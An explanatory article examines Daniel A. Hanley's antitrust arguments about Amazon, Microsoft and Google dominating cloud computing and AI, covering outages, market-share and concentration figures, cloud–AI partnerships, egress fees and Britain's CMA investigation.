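# Daniel A. Hanley on the concentration of cloud computing and what it means for AI

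## Hanley's writing on the cloud, from Amazon's dominance to AI

Daniel A. Hanley is an American legal analyst who writes about antitrust law and how it applies to technology companies. Hanley argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own so much of the world's rented computing power that they can control the markets that run on it, especially artificial intelligence. Hanley makes most of this argument in two pieces. The first is an April 2020 article about Amazon in ProMarket, a publication of the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago. The second is *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024), a report of about fifty pages that Hanley wrote with Max von Thun, with support from the Mozilla Foundation.

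Both authors work at the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against concentrated economic power and wants governments to break up or regulate dominant companies. Hanley was a policy analyst there in 2020, and Washington Monthly's author page, *Daniel A. Hanley*, still listed Hanley as a senior legal analyst at the institute in October 2026. Hanley has a law degree from the University of Connecticut and researches technology, antitrust and legal remedies, according to the institute's staff page, *Daniel Hanley*. The institute's funders include the Hewlett Foundation, Omidyar Network and Open Society Foundations, according to a disclosure in ProMarket. Hanley's pieces are advocacy for one side of the debate.

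### What a cloud provider sells

Cloud computing means renting processing, storage and software from a provider's data centres instead of owning the machines. A young company with a video-call service could buy servers, find a building with enough power and cooling, and hire people to replace broken disks. Or it could open an account with a provider, start fifty servers within minutes, shut thirty of them down at night when few people are calling, and pay for what it uses.

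The bottom layer of this business is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which gives customers raw servers, storage and networking on which to install their own software. On top of that layer, providers sell finished tools such as databases and, more recently, access to AI models. The three large providers, called hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Each groups its data centres into regions, such as Northern Virginia, and customers choose the region where their servers run.

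### The 2020 case against Amazon

Hanley wrote the ProMarket article in the first weeks of the Covid-19 lockdowns, when office work and much of social life had moved online. Slack had added 2.5 million users in a single week, and more than 600,000 people had downloaded Zoom in one day. Hanley called the apparent variety of online companies a façade, because Zoom, Slack, Netflix, Reddit and Twitter all ran on AWS. Apple, General Electric and Yelp also relied heavily on it, and Apple alone paid Amazon $30 million a month. Hanley described such payments as "digital rents", likening Amazon to a landlord who collects from every tenant, whichever of them does well.

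Part of the article is an ordinary antitrust complaint. Hanley put AWS's share of the IaaS market at 48 percent and accused Amazon of using its view of customers' business to copy a successful product, the database MongoDB. But most of the article is about what happens to everyone else when one company's machines stop working, which antitrust lawyers discuss less often.

Hanley's description of the situation as "near-total dependence" was too strong even for the article's own examples. Netflix ran its accounts and recommendations on AWS but streamed its video from its own equipment, much of it inside internet providers' networks. Zoom handled much of its call traffic in its own data centres and added Oracle as a supplier later that month. Big customers had some room to spread their computing around, though a small firm with two engineers had much less.

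### Does one company's failure take down the internet?

Hanley described AWS as a single point of failure, the engineering term for a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. He pointed to its outages in March and June of 2018, when significant parts of the internet failed along with it. He also cited a mistake by one AWS employee that took down the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Vermont Public Radio. The article gives no date for it, but it matches the outage of February 2017, when an engineer working on Amazon's storage service in Northern Virginia mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended.

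Better evidence came five years after the article. On October 20, 2025, two automated programs that maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, interfered with each other in the Northern Virginia region and left the database with an empty address record, so other systems could no longer find it. Many of Amazon's own services keep their working data in DynamoDB, so they failed too. Snapchat, Signal, Roblox, and British bank and tax websites went down. Amazon needed about fifteen hours to restore normal service.

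Hanley had the mechanism right, but whether concentration makes the internet less reliable overall is harder to say. Suppose a hundred firms run their own servers, and each is down for ten hours a year at random times. If they all move to one provider that is down for five hours a year, each firm's downtime halves, and the total falls from 1,000 hours to 500. But before the move, it was rare for more than two firms to be down at once, and now all hundred are down together for five hours a year. If the firms are a country's banks, that is much worse than scattered failures, because nobody can switch to a bank that still works. Hanley's concern about simultaneous failure therefore applies even if AWS is more reliable than the servers it replaced.

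The Pentagon seemed about to build the same weakness into national defence. It planned to give one vendor the entire contract for Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud for the whole department, including cyber defence. Microsoft won the bidding, and Amazon obtained a temporary injunction in February 2020. Hanley objected to a single award, whichever company won it, and preferred to split the work among several companies.

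That is roughly what happened. The department cancelled JEDI in July 2021, and in December 2022 it awarded the successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The department said its needs had changed, and Amazon's lawsuit had already delayed the contract for well over a year, so it would be a stretch to call this outcome a victory for the argument about concentration. The Pentagon no longer depends on one company, but it still depends mostly on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three large providers that Hanley's later work is about.

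### Would the AT&T remedy help?

Hanley modeled his proposed remedy on the 1984 break-up of AT&T, which produced seven regional companies and a separate one that kept the long-distance and manufacturing businesses. He proposed splitting Amazon into a set of regional cloud companies and a separate e-commerce company.

Separating Amazon's retail business from its cloud business would remove one motive for spying on cloud customers that are also retail rivals. It would not prevent outages, because the same data centres would fail in the same way under a new owner. Only the regional split in the plan could make the internet more resilient.

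AWS was already divided into separate regions when the October 2025 outage began in one of them, Northern Virginia. The outage affected the rest of the world in two ways. Many customers ran everything in Northern Virginia, and a break-up would leave them just as exposed. Some of Amazon's worldwide functions, including updates to the system that controls who may access what, also depended on that region. A break-up would help with the second problem, because independent companies would have to build their own versions of those functions, making a fault in one company less likely to spread to another.

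A regional break-up would also make it harder for customers to protect themselves against outages. A careful customer today can keep a standby copy of its service in a second AWS region, with the same tools and under the same contract. After a break-up, it would have to deal with two companies whose systems might become less compatible over the years, and some customers would probably decide that the standby was no longer worth the trouble. Much would depend on whether regulators made the new companies keep their systems compatible. Hanley does not discuss this in his short 2020 article.

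The telephone comparison is inexact in a second way, which helps Hanley's argument. A household's telephone line ran to one local company, so the regional firms of 1984 began as local monopolies. But a business in Ohio can rent servers in Oregon, at least for work that does not need an instant response, so regional cloud companies could compete for the same customers from the start. A cloud break-up therefore looks more promising as a way to create competition than as a way to prevent outages, although outages take up more of the article.

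### From Amazon to AI

By 2024, Hanley was writing with von Thun about who will control AI. Their criticism had widened from Amazon to all three large cloud providers and, to a lesser extent, Apple, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia.

Von Thun and Hanley argue that an AI developer needs compute (the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run models), data, capital, skilled staff, and access to products people already use. The largest technology companies have the most of each. A start-up that cannot afford to train a foundation model (a large general model on which others build applications) makes a deal with a cloud provider. The start-up gets money and computing power, and the provider gets a stake in the company or privileged access to its technology. Von Thun and Hanley cite Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI and the $6 billion that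 Google and Amazon had put into Anthropic. The provider now both supplies AI companies and competes with them. It can favour its own models, exploit customers who have no alternative, and make leaving difficult, for instance by charging fees to move data out. Von Thun and Hanley want governments to block mergers, undo exclusive partnerships, make providers serve all customers on equal terms, require that customers can take their data elsewhere, and where necessary force the sale of cloud businesses. They want this done soon because, in their view, the big companies "have yet to fully entrench their power" over AI.

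Von Thun and Hanley acknowledge that a fair amount of this is prediction. They describe many of the harmful practices as already happening and others as "potential areas of concern", which they infer from how the same companies behaved in older markets. The footnotes also cite Hanley's own work rather often. For example, the claim that partners in an exclusive deal will shelve products that compete with each other rests on a law-review article about exclusive deals that Hanley published in 2022. The example given is Microsoft's retirement of its Cortana assistant after the launch of Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models. Cortana is a weak example, since Microsoft had withdrawn its phone apps in 2021, well before Copilot existed. The general claim may still be right, but it needs better examples.

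Von Thun and Hanley reuse some of the 2020 article in the report. They cite it for the charge that Amazon copied its customers' applications, and they again point to the AT&T break-up as proof that American authorities have broken up companies before. But they drop the idea of regional cloud companies and instead propose separating a company's cloud business from its AI services. They also leave out outages, and the four groups of harm in the report all concern competition.

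Von Thun and Hanley also turned the report into a short article, *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, for the website Inequality.org and the magazine *CounterPunch*. The article is blunter than the report, much of which is conditional. They write that competition in AI is "largely an illusion" and that six companies are rapidly closing it off.

### What Hanley wrote and what colleagues wrote

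The Open Markets Institute has published much more on the cloud, some of it by other people. Hanley contributed to *AI in the Public Interest*, its 2023 report on AI and monopoly, but is not one of its authors. Von Thun wrote *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, the institute's 2025 report on cloud infrastructure, with Claire Lavin, who had also contributed to the Mozilla-supported report. In its announcement of *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, the institute calls for treating the cloud as a utility, with a dedicated regulator, regular stress tests and a forced separation of cloud businesses from their parent companies.

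That report returns to the concern about breakdowns that Hanley raised in 2020. The announcement gives an odd example, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which began with a security company's faulty update to Windows computers, not in a cloud provider's data centre. The AWS failure of October 2025, a few months after the report, would have been a much better example.

The Open Markets Institute has also published documents under its own name. In *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a submission to a European Union consultation, it warned that the planned law would fail if it ignored the dominance of the three American providers. A February 2026 issue of the institute's *The Corner Newsletter* discussed the specialised AI chips that Google and Amazon design and keep within their own clouds. The newsletter's September 22, 2026 issue presented IBM's decades of control over mainframe computers as a warning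 about cloud and AI monopolies.

In a set of predictions for 2026 in ProMarket, Hanley proposed that Congress or the states outlaw every merger above a fixed size, so that judges and politicians would have no discretion to allow one. The proposal does not mention the cloud. If lawmakers applied it only to formal takeovers, it would also miss the AI partnerships that von Thun and Hanley criticized, which they argued big companies use to get what a merger would give them without merging.

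In October 2026 Hanley wrote directly about AI companies again. They had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down AI development together, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" and offered their own plan for structuring talks on AI safety.

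## How concentrated the cloud is, and why AI companies depend on it

In 2020 Hanley wrote that Amazon had 48 percent of the IaaS market. In 2024 von Thun and Hanley wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had roughly two-thirds of the cloud market. The two figures measure different markets, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give Microsoft and Google's combined share. The result would be about 19 percent, and they had nearly twice that.

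### Two figures for two markets

Hanley gave no source for the 48 percent figure in ProMarket, but it almost certainly comes from Gartner, a market-research company. Gartner (2019) put Amazon's share of worldwide IaaS revenue in 2018 at 47.8 percent and Microsoft's at 15.5 percent, which fits Hanley's remark that Amazon was more than three times the size of its closest competitor. Four months after Hanley's article, Gartner (2020) reported that Amazon's share had fallen to 45 percent in 2019 and Microsoft's had risen to almost 18 percent, which made Amazon about two and a half times as large.

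The two-thirds figure matches data from Synergy Research Group, another market-research company, which uses a wider definition. Besides IaaS, Synergy counts platform as a service (ready-made tools, such as databases, that developers use without managing the servers) and hosted private cloud (machines that a provider runs for one customer). Synergy's *Huge Cloud Market Sees a Strong Bounce in Growth Rate* lists first-quarter 2024 market shares of 31 percent for Amazon, 25 percent for Microsoft and 11 percent for Google, a total of 67 percent.

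The latest figures are lower. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's shares for the third quarter of 2026 as 26, 19 and 16 percent, or 61 percent together. Most of the fall from 67 percent comes from a change in how Synergy classifies revenue. In late 2024 it moved some of Azure's revenue into software as a service (finished applications sold over the internet), which it counts as a separate market. This reduced Microsoft's share, according to a footnote in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024). Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives joint shares of 61, 62 and 63 percent for the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The three companies' joint share therefore rose slightly for two years and fell back in the third, though rounding to whole numbers may overstate even these small changes.

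### Is the market becoming more concentrated?

Amazon's share of the IaaS market fell by ten points between 2018 and 2024, when it stood at 37.7 percent, according to Gartner (2025). Over the same years the combined share of the three large providers rose from about 67 to almost 71 percent, because Microsoft and Google gained more than Amazon lost.

Economists often summarise such changes with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40 percent adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each together add 400.

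ICLE, the International Center for Law and Economics, used the index in 2023 to argue that concentration in the cloud was no cause for concern. ICLE is a think tank that usually opposes antitrust intervention, and it was answering a request for information from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It took Synergy's shares for early 2023, which were 32 percent for Amazon, 23 for Microsoft, 10 for Google, 4 for Alibaba and 3 for IBM:

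32² + 23² + 10² + 4² + 3² = 1,024 + 529 + 100 + 16 + 9 = 1,678

That left 28 percent of the market. If one firm had all of it, it would add 784 points (28²), for a total of 2,462. If 28 firms had 1 percent each, they would add only 28 points, for a total of 1,706. ICLE pointed out that even 2,462 counted as "moderately concentrated" under the merger guidelines of the time, which set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500.

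In December 2023 the US antitrust agencies lowered that line to 1,800, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) described as a return to the levels of 1992. ICLE's upper figure is now far above the line, but it was never realistic, since a firm with 28 percent would have been larger than Microsoft. IBM was fifth with 3 percent, so none of the remaining firms can have had more than that. Nine firms with 3 percent and one with 1 percent would add 82 points. The highest possible total is therefore about 1,760, so ICLE's conclusion still holds narrowly under the new guidelines.

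The same correction matters even more for late 2025. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives Synergy's shares for the fourth quarter as 28, 21 and 14 percent, whose squares add up to 1,421. If one firm had the remaining 37 percent, the total would be 2,790. Based on these three shares alone, the market could therefore be anywhere from moderately to very highly concentrated. But the fourth-largest provider had about 4 percent, so the maximum is 1,566.

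The table applies this method to both definitions of the market. The ranges are approximate because the published shares are rounded.

| Period and source | Market | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Together | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Gartner | IaaS only | 47.8 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 67.3 | 2,600–2,650 |
| 2024, Gartner | IaaS only | 37.7 | 23.9 | 9.0 | 70.6 | 2,140–2,210 |
| Early 2023, ICLE | Wider market | 32 | 23 | 10 | 65 | 1,680–1,760 |
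| Late 2025, TechInsights | Wider market | 28 | 21 | 14 | 63 | 1,420–1,570 |
| Third quarter of 2026, Haranas | Wider market | 26 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 1,350–1,390 |

The market for raw servers (IaaS) is highly concentrated under the current guidelines, but the wider cloud market is not. Von Thun and Hanley's word "oligopoly" fits both, since three firms hold more than 60 percent of each. It is much harder to show that concentration is rising. In the wider market the concentration index has fallen, although Synergy's reclassification of Azure accounts for part of that. In the IaaS market the index fell by more than 400 points even though the three firms' combined share rose, because Amazon lost share to the other two and the three became closer in size. Hanley's 2020 warning about a single dominant company applies somewhat less now than it did then, but the 2024 warning about three companies still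 mostly applies.

### What market shares leave out

The agencies use the index to screen mergers, and they presume a merger illegal when it leaves the market above 1,800 points and raises the index by more than 100. Crossing 1,800 is not in itself an offence. A large market share can also come from a better or cheaper product, so critics of Hanley's position want evidence of actual harm.

ICLE offers evidence of the opposite. Amazon charged 14 cents a month to store a gigabyte in November 2010 and 2.3 cents in May 2023. ICLE also cites the economists Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, who found that Amazon's storage prices fell by about 12 percent a year from 2009 to 2013 and about 25 percent a year from 2014 to 2016, after Microsoft became a serious competitor. Customers can also go back to owning their machines, as the file-storage company Dropbox did when it left AWS. ICLE adds that the cloud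 accounts for only 7 to 12 percent of the world's spending on information technology.

This is a good answer to the claim that three large providers cannot compete with one another, but a weaker one on AI. ICLE itself quotes a finding from January 2022 that Amazon's prices for renting graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, had not fallen since at least 2017. It blames the shortage of chips, which is fair, but a shortage also lets a supplier choose its customers. Owning the machines is also a bigger undertaking for an AI developer than it was for Dropbox. Dropbox needed storage for its users' files, while a company that wants to train a leading model needs a data centre that costs billions of dollars.

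The published market shares are also a poor guide to who controls computing power for AI. Gartner (2026) forecast that customers would spend $42 billion on AI-optimised IaaS in 2026, nearly double the year before but still a small part of the cloud market. A company could therefore have a modest share of that market and a large share of the advanced chips. The shares count only revenue from computing that providers rent out, so Google's share excludes the computing it uses to train its Gemini models on its own chips.

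### How a start-up acquires a sponsor

Von Thun and Hanley begin their argument about dependence with chips. They put both Nvidia's share of designing the most advanced chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of manufacturing them at roughly 80 to 95 percent. Developers have also built their work around CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so a rival chip has to be good enough to justify rewriting code. When chips are short, the large technology companies can outbid everyone else, and many of the chips end up in their clouds.

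This pushes start-ups into deals with cloud providers, which can supply both money and chips. In return, the provider gets a stake in the start-up, privileged access to its models, and a large customer. If the deal is exclusive, other cloud providers cannot compete for that customer, which von Thun and Hanley expect to raise prices.

Much of the money in such a deal returns to the provider. Suppose a provider invests $1 billion and the start-up spends $800 million of it on the provider's servers. The provider books $800 million in sales, which raises its market share, and still owns its stake in the start-up. An independent investor who put in the same amount would get only the stake.

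In January 2025, FTC staff reported finding terms of this kind in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, based on information the agency had ordered the companies to provide. The cloud providers had received equity, certain revenue-sharing rights, and varying degrees of consultation, control and exclusivity. They had also required the developers to spend much of the investment on the providers' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for developers to change providers, and give the providers sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. They did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law, or determine how much harm the deals had done.

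### Microsoft, OpenAI and the word "exclusive"

Von Thun and Hanley's main example is OpenAI, which they say had to use Azure as its exclusive cloud provider. The claim was correct. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. Von Thun and Hanley should have cited that announcement. They instead cite a November 2016 page, published well before Microsoft invested, on which OpenAI calls Azure only its "primary" cloud platform.

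They also reported that Microsoft held close to 50 percent of OpenAI and was entitled to 75 percent of its profits. They argued that neither company had much reason to compete with the other, because OpenAI would not want to upset its main supplier and Microsoft would not want to build models that undercut its own investment. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that Microsoft could now pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) independently, which suggests that it had not been free to do so before. This gives their argument some support, and is better evidence for it than the retirement of Cortana.

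Anthropic's deals were less restrictive. It took money from both Google and Amazon, and von Thun and Hanley acknowledge that Amazon did not appear to demand exclusivity. Amazon's engineers and AWS customers got privileged access to Anthropic's models, but Google could still compete to supply Anthropic with computing power. In November 2025 Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. All three large providers could then sell computing to Anthropic, and all three had a financial interest in its success.

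### Would Hanley's ban have applied?

In the law-review article *Per Se Illegality of Exclusive Deals and Tyings as Fair Competition*, Hanley (2023) argued that many exclusive deals should be illegal per se, meaning that a court would not consider justifications once a deal met certain conditions. Much of the 2024 report's treatment of partnerships draws on this article. American courts now judge most exclusive deals under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits, usually with economists on both sides. Hanley thinks this makes cases too hard to win, and counts only about seventeen federal cases over exclusive deals since 1998.

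Hanley models the rule on a 1949 Supreme Court decision about petrol stations. The Court struck down an oil company's exclusive contracts although they covered only about 7 percent of the market, partly because such contracts already covered about two-thirds of the industry. Under Hanley's rule, an exclusive deal would be illegal in any of several situations, including these:

- A firm with at least 30 percent of its market makes exclusive deals with all its customers, suppliers or distributors.
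- The customers, suppliers or distributors bound by a firm's exclusive deals have at least 30 percent of their own market.
- The three leading firms have at least 50 percent of their market and use exclusive deals.

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI would not violate the rule about a firm's own share, since Azure had less than 30 percent of the cloud market and most of its customers were free to go elsewhere. The rule about the three leading firms also fits badly, because Amazon and Google had not bound Anthropic in the same way. The rule about customers fits better. Under it, the deal would have been illegal if OpenAI's market is AI chatbots, where ChatGPT's share was well above 30 percent, but probably legal if a court chose a broader market, such as all business software that uses AI. With a bright-line rule, a court would not have to weigh benefits, but the parties would still argue over how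 to define the market. Amazon, for example, is above 30 percent in Gartner's IaaS market and below it in Synergy's wider one.

Hanley also proposes a simpler test, which would ban firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue from tying one product to another. Microsoft is far above that limit, but the ban would apply only if an investment counts as a product that Microsoft tied to its cloud service.

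Hanley finds most justifications for exclusivity unpersuasive and thinks companies can get the same benefits in less harmful ways. The usual justification is that nobody would build an expensive supercomputer for a customer who might leave next year. Anthropic's history supports Hanley, because Amazon and Google invested billions in the company without an exclusive contract. A provider can also protect itself by having the customer commit to a minimum amount of spending, which leaves the customer free to buy more elsewhere. But Hanley counts strong financial inducements as a form of exclusivity, so the ban might also cover a large enough commitment.

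### New suppliers

Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing ended without a court case. By June 2024 Microsoft was using Oracle's data centres to provide OpenAI with extra capacity. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI committed to spend another $250 billion on Azure. Days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It had also signed contracts with Oracle, reportedly worth $300 billion, and with CoreWeave, worth about $22 billion.

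The most likely reason for the change is that OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build. That need grew large enough to break OpenAI's tie to Microsoft, although Von Thun and Hanley had expected dependence to keep start-ups tied to their sponsors.

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It had almost no cloud business in 2023, but by the end of 2025 it was taking in more than $1.5 billion a quarter. Nine neoclouds were among the forty largest cloud providers by mid-2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). In the third quarter Oracle had 4 percent of the market, SpaceX 3 percent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2 percent each. SpaceX bought the AI company xAI earlier in the year. It owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's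 largest AI data centre according to the research group Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026).

These companies are less independent of the large providers than they appear from the list. Anthropic's 2 percent probably comes from selling access to its models, which run largely on computers it rents from others, so it is still mainly a customer. CoreWeave disclosed before its stock-market listing that Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of its revenue in 2024, which means much of the new capacity reached AI developers through one of the large providers. Nvidia makes CoreWeave's chips and owns part of the company. SpaceX is independent of the three, but it develops its own AI models and would have the same reasons as Google to favour them. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit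 and some to merge.

The large providers have not shrunk either. Amazon's market share fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its cloud revenue grew by 39 percent, from $33 billion to $46 billion, because the whole market grew by 55 percent.

The new suppliers have eased the bottleneck for the biggest AI developers, which can now make several providers compete for their business. For everyone else, the main change is that a few more companies control the bottleneck. A start-up with $20 million can rent Nvidia chips from a neocloud, which may be enough to adapt an existing model to a particular job. Training a model that competes with the best would require billions of dollars and a place in the queue for chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are still among the few companies that can offer both.

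## Egress fees and other obstacles to leaving a provider

OpenAI could spread its work over several cloud providers because all of them wanted its business. Most customers have less bargaining power, and von Thun and Hanley argue that the large providers make it hard for these customers to leave. They accuse the providers of charging "excessive and arbitrary" egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud), giving discounts and credits to favoured customers, and using contract terms and technical limits to stop customers from switching. They also predict that a provider could use such limits to stop an AI developer from moving its models elsewhere or working with several providers at once.

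Von Thun and Hanley did no research of their own on these practices. They cite market studies by the British communications regulator Ofcom and the French and Dutch competition authorities, so their accusation is about as strong as those studies. The word "excessive" is well supported. *Dynamic Competition in the Cloud* (Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ofcom's 2023 study indicated that the three large providers charged egress fees five to ten times as high as those of smaller rivals such as OVHcloud and Oracle. "Arbitrary" is less apt, because providers usually let customers upload data for free and charge them to take it out, which makes commercial sense for a company that wants to keep its customers.

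### What it costs to move 100 terabytes

Providers publish a price per gigabyte, which falls as the volume grows. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated the cloud market after Ofcom, gives an example of such a tariff in the CMA's *Appendix M*, on egress fees. After a small free allowance, the first 50 terabytes cost 5 cents a gigabyte and the next 50 cost 4 cents. The bill for 100 terabytes is then:

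50,000 × $0.05 + 50,000 × $0.04 = $2,500 + $2,000 = $4,500

Amazon's list prices were higher in 2025, at 9 cents per gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes, 8.5 cents for the next 40 and 7 cents after that. The same transfer would have cost about $7,800.

A customer that leaves for good pays the egress fee once. Storing 100 terabytes costs about $2,300 a month at Amazon's 2023 price, so the $4,500 fee equals about two months of storage. The fee is annoying, but it would hardly stop a company that expected to save much by leaving.

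An AI developer that keeps its data in one cloud and rents chips in another pays egress fees on every transfer. If it sends all 100 terabytes each month, it spends $54,000 a year on these fees, about twice what it spends on storage. It can reduce the fees by keeping a second copy in the cloud where it rents the chips and sending only what has changed, but then it pays for storage twice.

Even so, the fee may be small compared with the cost of the chips. Renting a thousand chips at $3 an hour costs about $2.2 million a month, so a developer renting that many is unlikely to choose a provider to save $4,500. The fee matters more to a developer with 5 petabytes of video, who would pay $200,000 for each full transfer at 4 cents a gigabyte. Egress fees therefore give developers with very large datasets a reason to rent chips where their data already is, but they do little to explain why AI companies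 in general depend on the large providers.

### Code, credits and contracts

Adapting an application to a new provider is often harder than moving its data. A company that uses a standard database such as PostgreSQL can run the same software at any provider with modest changes. But DynamoDB is Amazon's own product, with its own commands and its own way of organising records, and an application written for it uses those commands throughout. To move, engineers have to choose another database, reorganise the data to suit it, rewrite each part of the application that reads or writes records, and test everything. Biglaiser and colleagues mention Google's BigQuery as another database with this problem.

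Access rules and the skills that staff need also differ between providers. Some of these differences exist because providers have built better products, and customers told the CMA that they wanted to keep that innovation. A rule that made all clouds identical would remove the lock-in, but it would also remove a good reason to choose one provider over another.

Credits can tie a start-up to a provider before the start-up has paid anything. Suppose a provider gives a new company $100,000 of free computing. The company's engineers build on the provider's own database because it is convenient and free to them. When the credits run out, the company owes $8,000 a month. A rival offers the same service for 15 percent less, which would save $1,200 a month, but rewriting the software would cost $90,000. The company would need more than six years to recover that cost, so it stays. A smaller provider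 that cannot afford to give away $100,000 may never get the chance to compete for the company's business.

Committed-spend agreements can also make it harder to leave. A customer promises to spend a certain amount, say $3 million over three years, in return for a discount. If it moves a third of its work to a rival in the second year, it may still owe the full $3 million, so the rival has to beat a price that the customer has already agreed to pay.

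### What the British investigation found

According to the CMA's case page, *Cloud services market investigation*, the CMA opened its investigation in October 2023, after Ofcom referred the market to it, and published its final decision in July 2025. Von Thun and Hanley had seen the case as a chance for the CMA to show how such investigations could help competition in AI.

To judge whether egress fees affected customers' decisions, the CMA used figures for how much data British customers of the three large providers stored and how much they spent to calculate what moving the data would cost at list prices. It considered these scenarios alongside evidence from customers and information on the providers' costs. It could not rely only on what customers had paid in egress fees, because low spending could mean either that the fees were low or that they were high enough to stop customers from moving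 data.

The CMA published most of the results as ranges to protect confidential data. Moving all its data once would cost the average customer no more than 5 percent of its annual cloud spending if the cost were spread over a typical three-year contract, or less than 10 percent if it were paid in a single year. Using two clouds continuously could cost far more. For typical customers spending between £10,000 and £20 million a year, sending about half their stored data to another cloud every month would cost between 5 and 30 percent of their monthly spending, depending on their size and provider.

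Amazon and Microsoft objected that many customers pay less than the list price. Another provider said that customers using several clouds typically transfer less than 10 percent of their stored data each month. The CMA answered that they might transfer more if it were cheaper. That is a fair answer, but it means nobody knows how many customers the fees deter.

In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, conclude that egress fees do little to keep customers from switching. They cite a report for the European Commission that put one-off transfer costs below 1 percent of yearly cloud spending. They are probably right about a single departure, and the CMA's averages are consistent with that. But they go too far when they write that small businesses could always move their data freely. The CMA found that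 the smallest customers faced the highest fees in proportion to their spending, and that free allowances covered only part of their data.

The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) reports that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch providers each year. Some customers have no wish to leave. In the CMA's *Appendix O*, on customers' views, one company said that its provider had continued to meet and exceed its requirements. Only a few of the customers that had never considered switching named egress fees as a possible deterrent.

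The CMA concluded that egress fees and technical barriers harm competition, which supports two of von Thun and Hanley's accusations. It did not support their complaint about credits and discounts. It found that credits were not harming competition at the time, though they could if they became larger or covered more, and that rivals could profitably compete against committed-spend agreements in their current form.

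It also did not find that AI had yet changed cloud competition much. Few customers rented AI chips, and most of those who did were AI model developers. The evidence of lock-in therefore comes mainly from ordinary businesses, and von Thun and Hanley's claim that it extends to AI developers is still a prediction.

The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. It calculated that if weak competition raised prices by 5 percent, a figure it used only as an illustration, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. It mainly recommended that its board prioritize investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in the cloud. A British law on digital markets allows the CMA to impose tailored rules on companies with that status.

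In March 2026, however, the board decided not to open such an investigation into cloud services and to rely on voluntary steps by the two companies, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). It did open an investigation into Microsoft's business software. It also promised to review progress on the cloud after six months and said the companies needed to do more to help customers manage applications across several clouds.

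### When could a ban on egress fees do harm?

Biglaiser and colleagues built a mathematical model of why providers charge egress fees and what happens when a regulator limits them. Two providers compete over two periods. Each user's needs suit one provider better than the other, but those needs can change. For example, an AI start-up might choose Amazon for its flexible pricing and later prefer Google's chips. The providers set their egress fee and first-period price at the start, and their second-period price after users have chosen.

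Three costs determine the result:

- τ (tau) is how much a user loses from being with a provider that suits it badly.
- *s* is what a user spends on switching, apart from the fee, for example to rewrite software.
- *k* is what the old provider spends on sending the data.

Without regulation, each provider sets a fee of (2τ + *k* − 2*s*) / 3, which is always higher than *k* in the cases the model covers. Providers charge low prices at first to win users, then raise them once leaving has become costly, and too few users switch. A cap on the fee forces providers to lower their later prices, and this reduction outweighs any increase in the initial price. A cap always leaves users better off and providers worse off.

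Total welfare, which counts both users and providers, is highest when the fee equals *k*. A user then leaves only if the better fit is worth more than the full cost of the move. If the fee is zero, users ignore the provider's cost of sending the data, and too many switch. A ban is worse than no regulation if 5*k* + 2*s* is greater than 2τ.

In one of the paper's examples, τ is 1, *k* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.6. Without regulation, about 3 percent of users switch, although the best share would be 10 percent. A ban raises the share to 20 percent, which is further from the best. If *s* is 0.4 instead, 7 percent switch without regulation and 30 percent switch under a ban, while the best share is 20 percent. The ban is then an improvement, though a cap at cost is still better.

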